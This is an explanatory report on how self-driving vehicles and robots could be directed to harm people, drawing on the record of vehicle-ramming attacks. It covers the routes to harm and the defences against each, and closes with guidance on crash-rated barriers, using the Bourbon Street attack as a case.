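# Preventing Autonomous Vehicles and Robots from Being Directed to Harm People

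## How a self-driving vehicle or robot could be made to strike people

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that software can steer, accelerate and brake without a person at the controls. Engineers call the software, together with the sensors and computers it needs, an automated driving system (ADS). Software also moves delivery robots, drones, factory arms and humanoids, and AI that acts through any such physical body is called embodied AI. Most work on the safety of these machines deals with mistakes, but a smaller body of work deals with people who want a machine to hurt someone. That work starts from the long history of attackers driving ordinary vehicles into crowds. The earliest case that Jenkins and Butterworth could find for *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?* (2025) dates from 1964.

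Directed harm is injury that someone intentionally causes through a machine. When an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018, people were at fault, but nobody intended the car to hit anyone, so the death was an accident rather than directed harm. Federal investigators cited an inadequate safety culture at Uber and a safety operator who was looking at a phone, according to NBC Bay Area.

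A good accident record is only partial evidence that a machine is protected against someone who means harm. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails by chance, but a person who means harm looks for the conditions in which the protection fails. Some accident safeguards also help against deliberate harm. For example, a brake that stops the car for a pedestrian works the same way regardless of why the car was heading toward them.

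### From an order to moving wheels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels by how much of the driving software does. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines most of them in plain terms. At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with help from active safety features. At Level 1 the car can either steer or control its speed, and at Level 2 it can do both while the human supervises all the time. At Level 3 the human may stop supervising but must be ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes today's robotaxis (taxis without drivers), the human isn't expected to intervene, but the car drives itself only in the areas and conditions its maker has set. A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere. Level numbers in older documents can be misread because American regulators once had their own five-level scale. In DHS's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), an assessment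 by the US Department of Homeland Security, "Level 4" means full self-driving on the regulators' scale and something narrower on SAE's.

In a car with a driver, one person decides what the car will do and operates the controls. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* points out that other road users could therefore treat any car as essentially a person inside a machine. An automated driving system (ADS) splits that work into stages.

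A robotaxi ride begins when the rider types a destination into an app. The operator's computers check the account, assign a car and pass the destination on. Route software chooses the streets. Meanwhile, the car's sensors build a picture of what is nearby. DHS lists these sensors as lidar (which measures with pulses of light), radar, cameras, ultrasonic sensors for parking, and satellite positioning. Planning software uses the picture to choose the car's path for the next few seconds and its speed at each point. Control software turns that plan into motion commands, such as steering and braking, which the motors and brakes carry out. According to DHS, most designs make these driving decisions entirely on board, though many can also take in information from outside.

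A rider's request specifies only a destination. People in the road are considered later, at the planning stage, where the software treats them as things to avoid. A rider who wanted to hit someone would therefore have to get past software designed to prevent it. An instruction that enters at a lower level meets fewer of those checks, and at the lowest level the brakes and motors carry out the last command they received. An independent safety layer addresses this weakness because it keeps working even when the software giving the commands is wrong or compromised.

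Robots act on instructions through a similar series of steps, but the first step, the instruction itself, is much less restricted. A robotaxi accepts little more than an address, while many robots take instructions in ordinary language, which can name an object, an action or a person. A rule to keep away from people works for cars but does not suit a robot whose job is to hand someone a cup or help them out of bed.

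### Five routes to harm

The oldest method is for a person to drive the vehicle into people, which requires no automation. This is possible in every vehicle from Level 0 to Level 2, and in any more automated car that still has a working wheel and pedals. The computer scientist Jeremy Straub observed in CBS News' *Could new car tech stop terrorists' vehicle attacks?* that ordinary drivers try to avoid pedestrians, while an attacker aims for them. Typical collision-avoidance systems are designed for ordinary drivers, so they warn first and brake only at the last minute. Safeguards against this method include physical barriers in the street and systems inside the vehicle that limit its speed and block attempts to drive it into people.

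A harmful order can also come from an authorised user, meaning the rider, owner or worker whom the machine is supposed to obey. Passwords don't prevent this. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting the orders the machine accepts and making it refuse dangerous ones. Robotaxis already accept only a narrow range of orders. General-purpose robots are harder to make safe because the same order can be harmless in one room and dangerous in another, and the robot's software has to tell the difference.

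Staff of the operating company have powers that customers lack. Some give remote assistance, advising a vehicle that continues to drive itself, which leaves the car's own checks in place. In some systems, staff can also steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle remotely, which gives control to a person who sees the street only through cameras. Other employees can change the software. Because insiders could abuse this authority, companies should give each role only the powers it needs, record how people use them, and require a second person's approval for the most dangerous. The problem grows with the business. Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs teleoperators as well as cars to expand.

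Hijacking occurs when an intruder takes control of a vehicle or robot without authority. DHS explained in 2017 that this was a growing concern because of changes in car design. Car makers had designed parts such as tyre-pressure sensors and brakes to work independently, but were now connecting them to one another, to phones and to outside networks. This made the parts more vulnerable and more attractive to hackers. DHS also raised the possibility of attacks on several vehicles at once, which a single driver could not carry out. The defence against hijacking is computer security, with an independent safety layer in case that security fails.

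Someone can also feed the machine false signals or scenes (spoofing), so that it misjudges its surroundings or position and causes harm while following its own rules. Unlike the other methods, this involves no order to the machine and no break-in, so an ability to refuse bad orders offers no protection. The defence is to compare independent sources of information and to slow down or stop when they disagree.

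UNICRI, the United Nations crime and justice research institute, uses broader categories that some readers will meet in policy papers. It separates the "use" of AI by terrorists from its "abuse", meaning attacks on an AI system's operation. Hijacking and spoofing are mostly abuse in this sense, and a harmful order from an authorised user is use. These categories are too broad for assigning work because they group hijacking with spoofing, and the people who guard a company's network seldom decide what a sensor should do in conflicting conditions.

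### How many machines, and what people have done with them

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500. Service reached 14 cities in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 American metropolitan areas by late October (Herger, 2026).

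In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulators' data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Hubbard also found that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. These empty miles may matter as much for preventing misuse as the number of rides, because an empty car has nobody aboard to notice that something is wrong and call for help. All these counts exclude robots and the competitors of Waymo, which is the clear leader in the United States.

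News and court reports up to early December 2026 appear to contain no case in which someone directed a self-driving vehicle to strike people. However, a company or police force could know of an incident it has not disclosed, and large driverless fleets are so recent that the lack of known cases is weak evidence about the years ahead.

The closest case to have reached a court is that of Farhad Salah, an Islamic State supporter living in Sheffield, England, who planned to put a bomb in a vehicle and control it remotely. The press called it a "driverless car", but a person would have driven it from elsewhere, and the plan did not involve ramming people. The court heard that Salah hoped to harm others without being hurt. The first jury could not agree, and a second convicted Salah by ten votes to two, ITS International reported. Salah was sentenced to 15 years in 2019. Police had stopped the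 plot in its early stages, according to The National.

Drones have a worse record. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report by the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre and UNICRI, describes Islamic State attacks with explosive-carrying drones from about 2016, the first of which killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Human pilots largely controlled these drones. As of 2021, the two bodies had found only limited evidence that any terrorist or other non-state group had used, or tried to use, drones with AI.

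People have misused robotaxis in more ordinary ways. *Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a thief left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo with a large haul of activewear, the city's first reported getaway of this kind. In September, San Francisco police stopped another Waymo after a tip from the company and arrested two juveniles who had a loaded rifle, according to *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026). In both cases people used the car for transport, not as a weapon, and the second case suggests that an operator's ability to see into the cabin is a safeguard.

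### The early warnings, and the reply

The FBI warned about self-driving cars in 2014, in a restricted report by a strategy group in its Directorate of Intelligence. The Guardian obtained the report, and the phrase "lethal weapons" was widely repeated. But the passages quoted in IBTimes UK's *FBI Fears Self-Driving Cars Could Become 'Lethal Weapons'* are mostly about criminals who, with both hands free and their eyes off the road, could for instance shoot from a moving car. That forecast concerns passengers, and the armed riders in San Francisco fit it better than a ramming would. The FBI also expected the police to benefit. Black (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, says the bureau saw both new threats and new opportunities. One reader of Techdirt's *FBI Thinks Driverless Cars Could Be Criminals' New Best Friends* (2014) was sceptical, and asked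 whether people had made the same argument when someone invented the first car or the first van.

UNCCT and UNICRI dealt more closely with directed harm, warning that autonomy could let terrorist groups carry out one of their most traditional kinds of attack from a distance, without a follower having to die or risk arrest. They said that their scenarios implied nothing about likelihood. Black had repeated the Finnish security firm F-Secure's claim of "concrete evidence" that Islamic State was considering self-driving cars for attacks. UNCCT and UNICRI cited the same claim, along with a 2016 video of a crude remote-controlled car, but still concluded that nobody had found concrete evidence that terrorists were interested in using AI or intended to do so. Their judgement seems safer to rely on, at least for the period up to 2021.

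They also raised the main counterargument, which is that a plot to ram people with a vehicle would fail if the vehicle detected pedestrians and braked or steered away.

R Street Institute's *Autonomous cars could stop vehicle-ramming terrorism* summarizes an argument that Caleb Watney, a technology policy associate at an American think tank, made in 2017 after a man drove a pickup truck down a Manhattan bike path and killed eight people. Anyone with bad intentions can already run people over, Watney argued, and self-driving cars would make the crime take much more effort, though not make it impossible. The fuller article, Inverse's *Autonomous Cars Could Stop Vehicle-Ramming Terrorism*, adds that manufacturers might leave out the manual takeover, or even the steering wheel. After the New Orleans attack of January 2025, the engineer Missy Cummings told ABC News that a self-driving car might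 have gone down Bourbon Street but would never have accelerated through a group of pedestrians.

This argument seems right for the first two routes. Without a steering wheel, an attacker would have to get the vehicle to do what its planning software is designed to prevent. But the argument assumes that the software still controls the vehicle and perceives the street correctly, and hijacking or spoofing can make that assumption false. Cummings accepts this, warning in the same interview, in Good Morning America's *A self-driving car 'never would've accelerated,' experts say of New Orleans attack*, that a large-scale hack could snarl a whole city's traffic. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies terrorism at Ohio State University, told ABC News that self-driving cars could make some kinds of attack impossible and other kinds possible. A 2025 House bill would have Homeland Security study future misuse of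 autonomous vehicles.

A second weakness in Watney's argument is that automation protects a street only from automated vehicles, and an attacker can choose a vehicle without it. The attackers in Nice, New York and New Orleans all drove rented trucks.

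## What the record of vehicle-ramming attacks shows

In *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (2025), Jenkins and Butterworth count 324 attacks worldwide from 1964 to July 2025. Both work at the Mineta Transportation Institute at San José State University in California. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency credited their earlier research as a main source for its 2024 guide to vehicle incidents.

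The count includes an attack, planned or not, only if the driver used the vehicle to terrorise the general public. It excludes attacks on people the driver knew, attacks on government staff or buildings, and road rage against other vehicles. The exception is Israel and the Palestinian Territories, where eight of the listed attacks were on soldiers, police or checkpoints.

Jenkins and Butterworth also leave out the drivers who pushed into Black Lives Matter protests in the United States in the summer of 2020. They examined 52 of those incidents separately and judged 19 clearly malicious and 16 possibly so. But in almost all of them the driver moved at less than full speed and wanted to frighten the marchers rather than kill them.

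The table gives their figures for 2013 to mid-2025.

| Country | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 85 | 56 |
| Israel and the Palestinian Territories | 70 | 27 |
| China | 20 | 163 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 17 |
| France | 12 | 88 |
| Germany | 12 | 32 |
| Canada | 8 | 27 |
| Australia | 7 | 5 |
| 29 other countries | 42 | 65 |
| Total | 270 | 480 |

The United States has had six times as many attacks as Britain, but it also has about five times as many people, so its rate per person is only slightly higher. Israel and the Palestinian Territories have had an unusually high number of attacks for their population. In *Smashing Into Crowds*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2019) analyse them separately because of the conflict there. They also warn that small attacks in China may go unreported, which would make the average attack there look deadlier than it is.

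Jenkins and Butterworth group together most members of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries. In these countries, 46 of the 156 attacks since 2013 were at public gatherings or on pedestrianised streets, but these caused 193 of the 251 deaths. One attack, in Nice, killed 86 people, but without it these places would still account for about two thirds of the deaths. A city that can protect only a few places should start with these. Jenkins and Butterworth argued in 2019 that preventing ramming altogether isn't a realistic goal, because any large city has too many vehicles and too many people on foot.

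### How Nice and Berlin bend the trend

On 14 July 2016, a driver inspired by Islamic State drove a 19-ton truck into the crowd at Nice's Bastille Day celebrations and killed 86 people. On 19 December, another Islamic State supporter drove a truck into a Christmas market in Berlin. Twelve people died, and the truck's automatic braking reportedly cut the attack short.

Those 98 deaths are 39% of the deaths in the OECD group since 2013. Without the two attacks, the average falls from 1.6 deaths per attack to about one. In France, the Nice attack killed 86 people, and the other 11 attacks killed two in total.

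Whether deaths trend up or down depends on the same two attacks. A straight line through the yearly totals from 2013 to 2025 slopes down if they are included, because so many deaths fall near the start of the period, and slightly up if they are not. Jenkins and Butterworth exclude them as statistical outliers and so report a slight increase. Excluding them is defensible, but a slope that two attacks can reverse is poor evidence about the next ten years. The trend in American deaths has the same problem, since a single attack in New Orleans caused a quarter of them.

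The number of attacks is a steadier guide than the number of deaths. It has risen gradually in both the OECD group and the United States, mainly because of attacks without an ideological motive. Some of the increase could reflect better reporting, as many rammings get little press coverage.

### Why other counts differ

Two other tallies cover only terrorism. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) reports at least 99 attacks since 2006, which killed at least 270 people. The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland started, lists 257 vehicle attacks between 1970 and 2019. They killed 808 people, excluding the attacks of September 11, 2001, which the database also classes as vehicle attacks.

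The biggest difference is the test of motive. The Global Terrorism Database requires a political, economic, religious or social goal, and evidence that the attacker wanted to intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims. It therefore has only 25 American cases in fifty years, compared with the 85 that Jenkins and Butterworth found in less than thirteen. But it also includes many attacks that Jenkins and Butterworth would exclude, since nearly half of its 257 attacks were on military, police or government targets, and they would leave out most of those.

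The Counter Extremism Project applies its own test loosely. Its list of terrorist attacks reasonably omits the deadliest attack of the 2024 and 2025 surge, in which a man angry about a divorce settlement drove into people exercising at a stadium in Zhuhai, China, in November 2024. But the list includes a driver who killed two people on a shopping street in Leipzig, Germany, in May 2026, although the project itself reports that the authorities did not believe the driver had a religious or political motive. The list also includes attacks on soldiers and buildings, and it combines more than two dozen West Bank attacks into a single entry.

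Researchers who study terrorist groups need the narrower counts, but Jenkins and Butterworth's are more useful for deciding whether to protect a street, because a barrier has to stop enraged drivers as well as ideological ones.

### Motives

In the OECD group, 77% of the attackers since 1964 had no known motive or appeared to be mentally disturbed, and they caused 37% of the deaths. The ideological minority caused most of the deaths, though a large share of those were in the Nice attack. Jenkins and Butterworth took the label "mentally disturbed" from press reports and say it isn't their own diagnosis.

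Motive can be hard to establish even when the police have the driver in custody. Four attacks within about five months show how varied the cases are.

The first attack was in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, on 20 December 2024. Taleb al-Abdulmohsen, a Saudi doctor, drove a rented car through the city's Christmas market for just over a minute, killing six people and injuring about 300. He had often spoken against Germany's acceptance of immigrants, and Jenkins and Butterworth called the motive clouded. According to the Associated Press' *Driver in 2024 Magdeburg Christmas market attack convicted of murder* (2026), investigators said he had apparently acted out of anger over a legal dispute and several failed criminal complaints, and had planned the attack alone. On 26 June 2026 the court sentenced him to life in prison and found "particularly serious" guilt, which rules out the usual possibility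 of release after 15 years. The Counter Extremism Project still lists the attack as terrorism.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 1 January 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar, an American army veteran, drove a rented truck into New Year crowds on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, where barriers had failed to keep vehicles out. He killed 14 people and died in a gunfight with police. He had pledged allegiance to Islamic State in videos he posted online, but investigators believed that he acted alone.

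On 26 April 2025, a driver with a history of mental illness rammed a street celebration honouring a Filipino hero in Vancouver, Canada, killing 11 people and injuring 32.

A month later, on 26 May, a man drove a minivan into crowds celebrating Liverpool Football Club's league title. According to early counts, more than 50 people were hurt. Police had closed the streets around the event, but the minivan appears to have got in by following an ambulance. Video shows it stopped and surrounded by an angry crowd, then reversing and accelerating forward. Police ruled out terrorism and first charged the driver with seven offences, including causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

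A vehicle operator that checked its customers against lists of terrorism suspects would probably miss most of the attackers in this record. Only eight of the 27 attacks between November 2024 and July 2025 had an ideological motive.

### Whether one attack leads to another

Jenkins and Butterworth concluded in 2019 that vehicle ramming spreads by example, across political lines, and they still think so. After the attacks in Magdeburg and New Orleans, an Afghan asylum seeker drove into a crowd in Munich in February 2025, and a German man with a history of mental illness did the same in Mannheim in March. These four deadly attacks took place in under eleven weeks, and the attackers had very little in common.

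The Counter Extremism Project gives more weight to propaganda than Jenkins and Butterworth do, and attributes much of the recent increase to Islamic State's calls for ramming attacks. The timing of attacks mostly supports Jenkins and Butterworth, who found no discernible response to al-Qaeda's calls for ramming, which began in 2010. A cluster of attacks did follow an article in an Islamic State magazine in November 2016, but the article came four months after the Nice attack, which may have inspired both its writer and the later attackers. A case in Quebec fits the Counter Extremism Project's view better. A driver killed a soldier there in October 2014, a month after an Islamic State spokesman had urged followers to use cars.

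This evidence does not prove contagion. The 2025 update does not test statistically whether the attacks cluster more than chance would produce. They may also cluster because crowded events are more common at certain times of year, such as the holiday season, when the Magdeburg and New Orleans attacks both occurred. Cities and fleet operators could still take inexpensive precautions for a few weeks after a widely reported attack. A city could add staff at its events, and a fleet operator could look more closely at unusual trips and at who is using remote controls.

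### Attacks since mid-2025

The Counter Extremism Project lists 13 more attacks from late July 2025 to July 2026, in which at least 11 victims died. None killed nearly as many people as the New Orleans attack. In several, the attacker used the vehicle first and then other weapons. An attacker in Michigan drove into a church in September 2025, then opened fire and killed at least four people. Four days later, an attacker in Manchester, England, rammed the gates of a synagogue and then used a knife, and two worshippers died.

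The attack near Berlin's Pride festival on 25 July 2026 followed the same pattern. Abdul Ballout drove a rented minivan into the crowd and then attacked people with a machete, killing one and wounding 29. Police shot him dead the next day. Ballout is an exception to the point about suspect lists, because he had already received a suspended sentence in Berlin for preparing a serious act of violence, but he was still able to rent the minivan.

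Two more recent cases show how the rules for counting affect which attacks are included. In August 2026 a driver in Caen, France, deliberately hit a group of people, killing at least one and injuring ten by the first official count. The Associated Press' *Car rams pedestrians in northern France, killing 1 and injuring 10* (2026) quotes the mayor as blaming "a fight that turned bad", and officials did not treat it as terrorism. In October a driver injured four or five people in Neustadt am Rübenberge, near Hanover in Germany. Police said that those involved apparently knew one another, according to The Straits Times' *Several injured in car ramming in northern Germany; suspects at large* (2026). Jenkins and Butterworth's rules would exclude the German case if the police are right, and perhaps the French one as well.

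### Would distance make attacks more likely?

All these attackers were inside the vehicle, and many of them died. If that danger puts people off, a machine that someone could direct from elsewhere might remove a restraint. The argument has four steps:

1. Ramming a crowd carries a high risk of death for the attacker.
2. That risk keeps some would-be attackers from trying.
3. Directing a vehicle from a distance takes the risk away.
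4. More people would therefore attack.

Jenkins and Butterworth argue only for the first two. The other two extend their reasoning to distant attackers, a concern UNCCT and UNICRI raised in 2021.

Of the 350 attackers involved in the 324 attacks, 96 died, or about 27%. Jenkins and Butterworth compare this with the risk of death for a British infantryman in the trenches of the First World War. But the figure includes attackers who got out to shoot or stab people, which seems to account for much of the danger. Attackers died in six of the 13 recent cases on the Counter Extremism Project's list, and in five of those six the attacker had also used a gun or a blade, or tried to. Someone who only drives probably faces a lower risk than 27%.

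It is harder to establish whether the danger deters people. Jenkins and Butterworth compare ramming with airline hijacking, which spread rapidly in the late 1960s, as ramming has not. They count 303 hijackings between 1968 and 1972. None of the 225 hijackers in the first two years died, and over the whole period about 5% did. (They put the risk at roughly 10%, but they divide deaths by the number of hijackings rather than hijackers.) In 1972 the share of hijackers who died rose to about 18%, and hijackings then fell steeply.

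That sequence fits deterrence, but it fits passenger screening equally well. The United States began to screen every airline passenger in January 1973, and Jenkins and Butterworth credit both the screening and the danger. Hijackers also tended to want things they had to be alive to enjoy, such as asylum or a ransom. A ramming attacker gets no such reward, so the tactic may be rare mainly because few people want to kill strangers.

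Fear of death clearly does not deter some attackers. In their 2019 data, Jenkins and Butterworth classed 17% of the attacks as confirmed or possible suicide attacks, and these caused 44% of the deaths. If fear of dying restrains anyone, it restrains people who want to kill and survive. Farhad Salah, the Sheffield plotter who hoped to harm others without being hurt, seems to have been one of them, but one case does not show how many such people there are.

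Attacking from a distance also removes only part of the attacker's risk. Nearly three quarters of ramming attackers survived, and survivors can expect prison, as in Magdeburg. Staying away from the scene helps an attacker avoid prison only if the police cannot work out who gave the order. A robotaxi operator has the customer's account and payment details, records of the trip and often video. Waymo's tip to the San Francisco police about two armed riders led to arrests while the riders were still using the service. These records are much weaker protection against an intruder, who has every reason to use someone else's account or none at all.

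However, intrusion takes more skill than ramming, which takes almost none. In the 2019 data, 71% of attackers used their own car or a family member's. Few people would be able to hijack a connected vehicle, willing to kill strangers, and deterred only by the danger of doing it in person. Such a person could be attracted by the chance to hijack several vehicles at once, a possibility DHS raised. The ramming record can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because no attacker in it has tried.

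The record is more informative about attacks committed in anger. The drivers in Liverpool and Caen do not seem to have planned their attacks. They lost their tempers while in control of a car. The same appears true of a man who was thrown out of one Hollywood venue in July 2025 and then drove into a crowd outside a nightclub, injuring at least 37 people. An angry passenger could not do this in a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car's software should keep it still when people are standing around it, although that can leave frightened passengers stuck inside. A city could therefore expect fewer impulsive attacks if most of its traffic became driverless.

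## Choosing and placing barriers against vehicles

A vehicle security barrier is a bollard, block, gate or similar object that has stopped a vehicle of known mass and speed in a crash test. It works regardless of the vehicle's software or the driver's intentions.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives its advice in the *Vehicle Incident Prevention and Mitigation Security Guide* (2024). In Britain, the guidance comes from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of government, and the National Counter Terrorism Security Office (NaCTSO), part of the police. Transit agencies can use *Anti-Vehicle Barriers for Public Transit* (2012), which the American Public Transportation Association (APTA) revised in May 2026.

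All of them recommend much the same procedure. The people responsible for a site identify where crowds gather, estimate how fast a vehicle could arrive, and change the street to slow it down. They then choose a barrier with a rating to match, keep access for emergency services, and assign someone to operate and maintain the barrier.

### Estimating and reducing the approach speed

A city with many busy places has to decide which to protect first. CISA offers a free self-assessment tool, developed with the Chicago police, that covers the surroundings, the vehicles that could get in and the people on foot. It gives each area a score from 0 to 100, and anything above 75 is of "elevated concern". A city can use the scores to rank its own sites, but they do not estimate how likely an attack is.

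The assessment should cover all the ground a vehicle could cross, because NPSA warns that attackers ignore traffic rules and drive on footways and grass. A specialist then works out the highest speed a vehicle could reach on each approach. British guidance calls this a vehicle dynamics assessment.

Speed matters so much because a barrier has to absorb the vehicle's kinetic energy:

E = ½mv²

Here E is the energy in joules, m is the mass in kilograms and v is the speed in metres per second. A 2,500 kg vehicle, roughly the weight of a large pickup truck, moving at 16 km/h (10 mph, or 4.44 metres per second) has an energy of ½ × 2,500 × 4.44², or about 25 kilojoules (kJ). Energy rises with the square of speed, so the same vehicle has four times as much energy at 32 km/h, or 99 kJ, and 222 kJ at 48 km/h. A vehicle twice as heavy has twice the energy at the same speed.

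Street design can therefore reduce the energy a barrier must absorb. Slowing this vehicle from 48 to 32 km/h removes more than half its energy. CISA suggests bends, chicanes (staggered obstacles that force a vehicle to weave), slopes and layouts that make a vehicle turn just before the barrier. APTA adds speed tables (long, flat-topped humps) for places with no room for a chicane. According to UK guidance quoted by the trade publication IFSEC Global, lower speeds also make barriers cheaper and easier to blend into the street. These savings are largest if designers consider security early, as CPNI, NPSA's predecessor, urged.

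### What a crash rating covers

The current international test is ISO 22343-1, from the International Organization for Standardization. It replaced an earlier international agreement, IWA 14-1, in September 2023 and became the default in Britain in 2024. British guidance still accepts ratings under IWA 14-1 and PAS 68, an older British specification.

ISO's *Security and resilience* (2023) describes a test in which a vehicle with no human driver hits a barrier once. The test house chooses a type of vehicle, such as a car, a 4x4 or a truck, and a speed, often 48, 64 or 80 km/h. It then measures the penetration distance, which is how far the vehicle gets past the barrier. The method covers distances up to 25 metres. According to ISO's list of changes, the 2023 edition also requires test houses to report the furthest part of the vehicle beyond the barrier.

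A buyer needs to know the penetration distance as well as the speed. If the test truck came to rest six metres past the barrier, people queuing two metres behind the barrier would not be safe. Debris can also fly forward, so NPSA and NaCTSO's *Hostile Vehicle Mitigation Considerations for Temporary Vehicle Security Barriers* (2025) recommends an empty zone between the barrier and the crowd.

American buyers more often see ratings from ASTM International, another standards body. Each rating combines a letter for the test vehicle with a speed in miles per hour. The table gives some of the ratings CISA lists, with the energy calculated from the formula above.

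| Rating | Test vehicle | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S10 | Test vehicle with a crumpling nose, 2,270 kg | 16 km/h | 23 kJ |
| S30 | Same | 48 km/h | 204 kJ |
| PU40 | Pickup truck, 2,300 kg | 64 km/h | 368 kJ |
| M30 | Medium-duty truck, 6,800 kg | 48 km/h | 612 kJ |
| M50 | Same | 80 km/h | 1,700 kJ |

An M50 barrier has absorbed about 75 times as much energy in testing as an S10 barrier, though both can be sold as crash-rated. For the PU and M ratings, a second code gives the penetration distance: P1 means one metre or less, P2 up to seven metres and P3 up to 30 metres.

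The ISO test does not cover a vehicle that creeps forward or rams the barrier repeatedly at low speed. It also excludes explosions, gunfire, hand tools and any attack on the barrier's controls. A barrier that passes may still not suit a particular street, and ISO covers suitability in a separate guidance document.

NPSA's own test for repeated ramming, the Vehicle Attack Delay Standard, rates whether a barrier withstands the attack for at least 30 or 60 seconds. NPSA and NaCTSO recommend that a temporary barrier have both kinds of rating, because passing one test doesn't show that it would pass the other. They also warn that a rating applies only to the layout tested. If the installer changes the layout, the buyer should ask how that affects performance.

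CISA advises checking for buried pipes, poor drainage and sinking soil before choosing a barrier's foundation. NPSA warns that a badly built installation may be impossible to detect afterwards.

CISA cautions that a barrier marketed as "tested" may not have passed, and that one marketed as "engineered" may have been tested only in a computer model. British buyers can look for the product in NPSA's catalogue, but it may be missing because it failed, because nobody tested it, or because the maker never submitted it.

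### Access, operation and upkeep

CISA advises organisers to agree in advance with the emergency services how they will get through the barriers, and to make sure that the barriers do not trap a crowd trying to leave or shut out disabled people. But APTA warns that hostile drivers can also exploit an emergency entrance. In Liverpool the minivan appears to have got in behind an ambulance, so someone needs to close an opening as soon as the authorised vehicle has passed.

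According to the guidance quoted by IFSEC Global, fixed barriers are preferable where possible because movable ones "are vulnerable to duress and deception techniques". Where vehicles must come and go, NPSA and NaCTSO want the site to decide who operates the barrier, when, and which vehicles that person may admit. The people responsible for the risk should approve a temporary barrier scheme only after hearing what danger remains.

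Movable barriers also need much more care. APTA recommends backup power, operator training, spare parts and regular cleaning. It also advises inspecting the barrier after any collision, even if it looks undamaged. A city comparing products should include these running costs. For places that hold events often, NPSA and NaCTSO say a permanent scheme is cheaper in the long run than repeatedly bringing in temporary barriers.

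### The barriers on Bourbon Street

New Orleans had bought barriers years before the attack of 1 January 2025. Federal officials pressed the city in 2017 to protect Bourbon Street, and it installed a system called the Matador, in which a steel bollard slides along a track to open or close the road. The City of New Orleans' *French Quarter Infrastructure Improvement Project* (2018) gives the bollard's strength as the reason for choosing it. In Reuters' *New Orleans’ planned new Bourbon Street barriers only crash-rated to 10 mph* (2025), a person with direct knowledge of the planning gave faster installation as another reason, because the federal government had already bid and priced the system.

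The 2018 operating plan called for the police and the city's homeland security office to close the bollards every night from 7 p.m. to 4 a.m., a period that included the time of the attack, about 3:15 a.m. Emergency vehicles would carry keys, and a staff member would be on duty at all hours.

Litter such as Mardi Gras beads jammed the tracks of the Bourbon Street bollards. The lock was set into the road, so workers often had to reach into filthy water to get to it, and Reuters' source said nobody would do it. Don Aviv, whose firm Interfor International had assessed the area's security, had also heard that the city lacked staff to move the bollards for deliveries, according to Security Management's *Reexamining the Physical Security Failures in Bourbon Street Attack*. Andone, Tsui and Tucker report in *Barricades were supposed to keep Bourbon Street revelers safe* that consultants warned in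 2019 that the system did "not appear to work" and urged the city to fix it immediately.

The manufacturer, Heald, replied that the system works with basic maintenance and cleaning. It said the bollards had not malfunctioned, because nobody had moved them into place before the attack. That may be true, but a barrier for a street known for litter has to work despite it, and the city should have tested for that before buying.

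Police1 reported that crews began removing the old bollards on 18 November 2024. On New Year's Eve the police were relying on a parked patrol car and lightweight barriers, and the attacker drove onto the sidewalk to get around the car. City councilmember Jean-Paul Morrell said the attacker would have got past working bollards in the same way. Reuters also concluded that neither the old bollards nor their replacements would have prevented the attack. The engineers who modelled possible attacks for the city had considered only vehicles on the roadway.

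The missing bollards were therefore probably less important than a heavy steel wedge farther along, which was lying flat. Video shows the truck driving over it. Aviv thinks the wedge would probably have stopped the truck if it had been up. Aviv had heard conflicting explanations, that it was broken and that staff had left it down for emergency vehicles.

Another problem is that the new bollards are rated for only 10 mph, lower than the speeds in the city's own engineering study. City officials did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about the choice, but the planning documents and Reuters' source explain it. Bourbon Street is open to traffic for much of the day, so staff have to put the barriers up and take them down daily. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald advised the city in April 2024 that bollards with the highest rating would need a crane or similar machinery each time. One worker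 can lift the chosen posts, which weigh 44 pounds (20 kg). The source said the main concern was vehicles at lower speeds, and that the posts could still slow or damage a faster one.

Ease of use was a reasonable priority after the experience with the Matador, since a strong barrier gives no protection if nobody puts it up. But the engineers had also looked at similar posts rated for 20 mph, which weighed 86 pounds (39 kg). These were about twice as heavy as the chosen posts but would withstand four times the energy from the same vehicle, which might have justified the cost of a second worker.

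Aviv's firm had recommended making most of the French Quarter's streets permanently pedestrian-only, which would reduce the need to move barriers every day. Charles Ramsey, a law enforcement analyst for CNN, objected to a permanent closure because people live there and businesses need deliveries. Andone and colleagues reported that by the afternoon of 2 January 2025 officials had raised the existing barricades and added portable barriers to block the sidewalk. The city planned to finish installing the new posts before the Super Bowl on 9 February.

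### Whether barriers save lives or move the danger

Barriers can stop a vehicle attack. At Glasgow Airport in 2007, a concrete pillar kept a vehicle full of incendiary devices out of the terminal. David Swindle, the detective who oversaw the police operation, credited the pillar and the members of the public who confronted the attackers. At the US Capitol in April 2021, a driver hit two police officers at a steel wedge barrier, killing one of them, but the barrier stopped the car. The Capitol attack is also a reason to keep guards away from the line of impact, as APTA recommends.

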